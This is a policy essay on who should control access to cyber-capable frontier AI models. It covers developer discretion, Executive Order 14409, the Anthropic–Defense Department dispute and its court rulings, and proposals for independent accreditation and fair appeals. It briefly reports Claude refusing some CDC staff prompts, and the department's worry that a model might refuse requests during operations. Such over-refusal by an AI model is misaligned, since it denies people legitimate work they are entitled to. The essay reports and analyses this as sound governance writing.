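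The engineer's firm has the best argument against use-based grants, which is that they multiply the paperwork. Suppose it has 50 testers who each work for 12 clients a year. Under an organisation test, the provider might review the firm once, in two hours. Under a use test, it would review 600 contracts, which would take 1,200 hours at two hours each. Instead, the firm could register each contract, with its target and dates, and the provider could check one in 20 at random, which would take 60 hours. If ten contracts were false and checks always exposed false ones, the provider would have about a 40% chance of catching at least one in a year. That might deter a firm that depends on its access, but not an employee who plans to misuse the model once and leave.

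## Who decides which uses serve the public

A developer, a government or an independent accrediting body could apply a use test. Whether a tester has an owner's permission is mostly a question of fact, but deciding whether a hospital's project should come before a bank's requires a judgement about the public interest, on which reasonable people will disagree.

| | Developer | Government | Independent body |
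|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Knows the model and sees requests, but may know little about the applicant's field | Knows about attackers and critical infrastructure, but needs the developer's help to examine the model | Can hire specialists, but sees only what others disclose |
| Speed | Minutes to suspend an account, days or weeks to approve one | Days in an emergency, often months otherwise | Slow until it has staff and rules |
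| Conflicts of interest | Sells access, and may compete with applicants | Uses the same models, and may favour allies or punish critics | May favour whoever pays for it |
| Accountability | To its owners and customers, and to courts under its contracts | To voters, legislators and courts, unless it acts in secret | Depends on the rules that set it up |
| Reach across borders | Wherever it sells, within the law | Strong at home, and abroad mainly through export controls | Only where developers and governments accept its decisions |

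### The developer's discretion

Developers make most of these decisions today, and their contracts give them wide latitude. OpenAI's enterprise terms of August 2026 allowed it to take any action it deemed necessary "in its sole discretion" to protect the safety, security and integrity of its services "or its business". Because the terms included its business, OpenAI could suspend a customer whose work was safe but commercially inconvenient. There is no evidence that it has done so, but a suspended customer would find it hard to prove, because the terms did not require OpenAI to give a reason.

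A developer needs some discretion because attackers invent new methods. If it could suspend access only for conduct listed in its contract, it would often act too late. But it could keep the power to act immediately and still accept a duty to explain its decisions afterwards.

Daybreak is weaker on appeals. According to its current help page, OpenAI's support staff cannot override a verification decision or grant access to an ineligible account. Applicants can retry only if the system lets them. As with account recovery, this rule keeps attackers from targeting support staff, but OpenAI could still let a separate team with access to the evidence reconsider the case. OpenAI invites approved members to contact support if the model blocks a clearly defensive request, but applicants it wrongly refuses have no similar route.

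Critics of Project Glasswing object to the developer choosing at all. By deciding who could use Mythos first, Anthropic also decided who could prepare for attacks by similar models. It had no criteria that anyone outside the company had agreed to, and no outside body could overrule it. Anthropic justified its choice by how many people depend on its partners' software, but a power company in Indonesia could not tell from this how many customers it would need in order to qualify.

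Even if everyone agreed on the criteria, someone would still have to judge who meets them. If Anthropic promised to serve "credible defenders" first, an American company might take that to mean the firms that run infrastructure for American consumers, while someone in a smaller country might take it to mean their own government's cybersecurity agency. Both readings are reasonable, and Anthropic could not choose between them using only what it knows about its model.

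The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for the first model of its kind. But it argues that further gatekeeping by companies or the government would concentrate power and draw money away from patching and stronger defences. It cites an estimate that open models are six to nine months behind the best closed ones. If that holds for cyber abilities, a defender who waits three months for approval loses a third to a half of the head start the restriction was meant to provide.

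Developers have responded differently. Gold reports Anthropic's view that a slower, more cautious approach is needed to slow an arms race with hackers. OpenAI's Sasha Baker said the company should not be the only judge and that it would take "some guidance from the White House". Such guidance addresses the complaint that a private company has too much power, but only by giving more influence to a government with its own interests. It also doesn't give refused applicants anyone new to appeal to.

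### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, and the Federal Register published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told federal agencies to set up the following process within 60 days:

1. The agencies develop a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
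2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is developing qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government can choose those partners together.

Developers do not have to take part, and the order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence. It also creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a company left off the list of partners could not rely on the order in court.

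The order tells agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. A developer that ranks applicants by how many people an attack on them would affect might serve these small organisations last. An elected government has a better claim than a company to decide that they should get access sooner.

Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) points out that the executive order provides no criteria for choosing trusted partners. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* quotes Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who warned that the government's role could lead to "weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. This is a prediction, but without stated criteria,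 a company would struggle to show that officials had excluded it for political reasons.

An earlier draft gave the government 90 days for its review. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, called the cut to 30 days a "game changer" because developers could comply without delaying releases, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). The shorter review also gives defenders access to a model sooner. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the review could be too short to find every risk, and that major developers could decline to take part. It adds that collecting details of models and threats in federal systems could attract attackers.

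The voluntary process did not stop the government from using compulsory powers. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict Anthropic's newest models. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agencies finished the framework by August, but the White House would not disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The White House had still not published it by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

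Some of this secrecy is reasonable. Attackers might learn what to ask a model from the questions in a test of hacking ability, although Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act has public criteria for its risk tiers. There is less reason to keep the rules for choosing partners secret, because an attacker gains very little from learning that a rural hospital takes priority over a games studio.

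On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement on safety controls, audits and outside evaluation. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as light regulation. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and said they would aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027. The auditors' task is to monitor the safety of models, and the White House's statement does not include any requirement that they examine whom a company refuses.

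### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

The government also uses the models it helps distribute. In a memorandum three days after Executive Order 14409, the president told national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. The government's dispute with Anthropic shows what can happen when it disagrees with a supplier about permitted uses.

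The customer was the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War. Its identity was never in doubt, and it had vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting the company a Top Secret facility clearance. The department had used special versions of Claude since March 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms allowed the department to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations with Claude, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

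In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and the department later designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.

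The department argues that elected leaders and their officials, not a supplier, should decide how the military acts within the law. It also feared that people could die if a model refused a request during an operation. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a vendor creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. This is a strong argument against a supplier that could switch off a weapon because it objected to a mission.

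Anthropic replied that it neither had nor wanted such power. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company had never objected to particular operations, and he offered to help the department move to another supplier. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI makes forms of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address.

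Anthropic knows a great deal about how reliable Claude is, and independent testers could check its claims about that. But knowing the model gives Anthropic no special authority over whether the law should allow more surveillance, which is a question for legislators. The department, however, was asking to judge its own uses by a standard that excluded only illegal ones. A lawful use can still harm the public, particularly when the law is older than the technology.

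Neither side could verify much about the other's conduct. Anthropic's two restrictions existed only in the contract. The company could not enforce them through the software or directly see how the department used Claude, so it had to trust the department to obey them. For the same reason, Anthropic could not easily sabotage a model already in use, and the government later dropped its claim that the company had backdoor access.

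Anthropic challenged the government's actions in two courts, which reached opposite results under different laws. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain* (2026) and Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describe the second ruling, which a federal appeals court issued.

| | District court in California, 27 August 2026 | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September 2026 |
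|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on defence purchasing | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
| Source of the risk | An adversary | Any person, even without bad intent |
| Why the department acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising the government | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Failure to follow procedure first | Unlawful, and not harmless | Harmless error |
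| Result | For Anthropic on most claims | For the department |

The courts also drew different conclusions from what appears to be the same incident. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some prompts from its staff. The district court found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix this and that nothing in the record showed the CDC was dissatisfied. The appeals court treated a refusal to answer one agency's researchers as evidence that Claude might fail when the department needed it. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, would have required malicious intent, according to Steptoe.

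On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear its case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The company argued that the ruling exposed firms to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, but he based this on only three major cases since 2018.

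The California ruling still blocks the first designation. But the department can exclude Anthropic's products under the second law, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that contractors that use Claude in defence work therefore face legal risk. The courts have been deciding whether the government could penalise Anthropic, not whether mass surveillance or autonomous weapons would be good uses of AI.

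### An independent accrediting body

An independent body could help with access decisions by accrediting applicants. A hospital that passed one review could then use the result with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. This would save everyone time, but a mistake would have wider effects, because an impostor who deceived the body could get into all three programmes and a legitimate hospital that it wrongly refused might get into none. Somebody would still have to approve each use, since the accreditation would describe only the hospital.

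The body could instead check how developers decide on access. Each developer would publish a responsible access policy stating which capabilities it restricts, what evidence applicants need for each use, how long decisions take and how to challenge them. The body would examine a sample of approvals and refusals to see whether the developer had followed its policy. Without such checks, the developer would only be promising to follow its policy, and it could change that promise.

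Third, the body could hear appeals and leave first decisions to the developers. It would need fewer staff, because most applicants would never come before it. This is probably the best place to start, because the body could learn from real disputes before anyone relied on it to accredit thousands of organisations.

A body that decides which uses serve the public would be independent only if its funding were secure. Suppose it spent $8 million a year to employ 40 people, and three developers each paid a third. A developer that disliked a decision could withdraw the money for about 13 of the staff. Charging applicants fees would shift the cost to people who may have little money, and would give the body a reason to approve those likely to return. A government grant would avoid both problems, but officials could threaten to cut it. A levy on all large developers, fixed by law for five years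 at a time, would make it harder for any one developer to apply pressure.

Choosing the body's members raises the same difficulty. A government that appointed them all could exclude its critics, while developers might choose people who hoped to work for them later. Legislators from more than one party could appoint most of the members for fixed terms, and security researchers, biologists and public-interest groups could nominate the rest. Members should not lose their seats because a developer or minister dislikes a ruling. The body should have to publish its budget and decisions, with confidential details removed, and courts should be able to overturn decisions that break its rules.

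Outsiders could also test the body's accuracy, as NIST will test DNA suppliers, by sending it false applications from impostors and honest ones from people with unusual careers. The test needs both because a body could catch every impostor by rejecting everyone without a university post, and a test that used only impostors would not reveal that it was also rejecting legitimate applicants.

The auditors that companies are hiring under the White House accord could take on some of this work. Asking them to examine 200 refusals a year would cost far less than setting up a new institution. But each company hires its own auditor, so the auditor has a reason to avoid findings that might lose it the contract.

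Recognition abroad would take longer. A panel in Brussels could certify that a hospital in Jakarta owns its patient portal, and an American developer could accept the certificate as evidence. But if US law required an export licence, the certificate would not replace it. A body with members from several countries might persuade governments to accept its findings, but it could not force them to.

### The minimum of a fair procedure

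Whoever decides will make mistakes, so a fair procedure should at least allow people to find and correct them. Suppose the hospital in Jakarta asks to test its own patient portal, and the provider refuses because a reviewer wrongly believes that an outside contractor owns it. To correct this mistake, the hospital needs several things:

1. **Published criteria.** The hospital has to know that ownership matters, or it will not know to send proof of it.
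2. **Reasons.** It may meet ten conditions and fail one. Unless the provider identifies that condition, the hospital might send more evidence of its identity, which nobody doubted.
3. **An appeal.** Someone other than the first reviewer must be able to look at the new evidence and reverse the decision.
4. **Conflict rules.** The person who hears the appeal should have no stake in the result. Anthropic sells a code-scanning product, for example, so nobody responsible for its sales should decide whether a rival security company gets access to the model.
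5. **Reports on refusals.** The appeal corrects one case. If reviewers make the same mistake with many foreign hospitals, each hospital sees only its own refusal, and the pattern appears only in the totals.

The reports should break refusals down by type of applicant, country, requested use and reason, and give the number of successful appeals. If a provider refused 5% of American hospitals and 40% of foreign ones, outsiders would know to investigate the difference. The difference alone would not prove bias, because the foreign hospitals' documents might be harder to check.

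These conditions do not guarantee good decisions. A provider could publish a rule that admits only American hospitals, apply it consistently and reject every appeal from hospitals in Jakarta. Publishing the rule would at least force the provider to defend it and let critics ask why hospitals elsewhere are refused access for the same use.

People and companies have some legal protection against government decisions. The district court held that the Fifth Amendment entitled Anthropic to a fair process before the government penalised it, although the appeals court excused similar failures under the other law. The amendment restricts only the government, so an applicant refused by OpenAI cannot rely on it. Similar protections in private access programmes would have to come from contracts, new laws or the companies' own policies.

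### Secrecy and delay

Providers could explain many of their criteria without helping attackers. OpenAI, for example, already publishes its rule that testers must have the owner's permission, and an attacker who knows the rule still lacks that permission. Providers might object that explaining their decisions would help attackers, and for some criteria they would be right. An applicant who learns that a provider rejects companies less than a year old could wait a year.

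The provider can publish what applicants have to show and keep secret how it detects lies. It could tell the hospital that it could not confirm who owns the portal, without revealing which databases it searched. If it suspected that a document was forged, it could say it could not authenticate the document and offer another way to prove the same fact. It could also limit the number of attempts to keep attackers from learning its methods by submitting many slightly different applications.

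In a few cases, even a general reason would reveal too much, for instance if an intelligence agency had warned the provider about an applicant. An independent reviewer with a security clearance could then examine the evidence in private. Private review is less fair to applicants, who cannot answer evidence they have not seen, so the provider should report how often it is used.

The other objection is that appeals slow down urgent defensive work. Suppose a provider refuses 1,000 of 10,000 applicants in a year and 300 of them appeal. If each appeal takes an hour, one full-time reviewer could hear them all in about two months. If 60 succeed, reviewers spend five hours for each defender who gains access. The appeals would delay other applicants only if the same reviewers handled both, so the provider should give appeals their own staff.

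A defender who appeals a refusal still has to wait, and attackers may exploit a flaw in the meantime. The provider could reduce the harm by offering a safer service, such as a scan that returns only suggested patches, until it decides the appeal. It would still need some proof that the code belongs to the hospital, but a mistake would do less damage.

When a current user appears to be preparing an attack, the provider should suspend the account immediately and hear the user's case afterwards, perhaps within three days, because the attack could happen before a hearing ended. A new application is rarely as urgent, because the applicant has no access while the provider considers the evidence.
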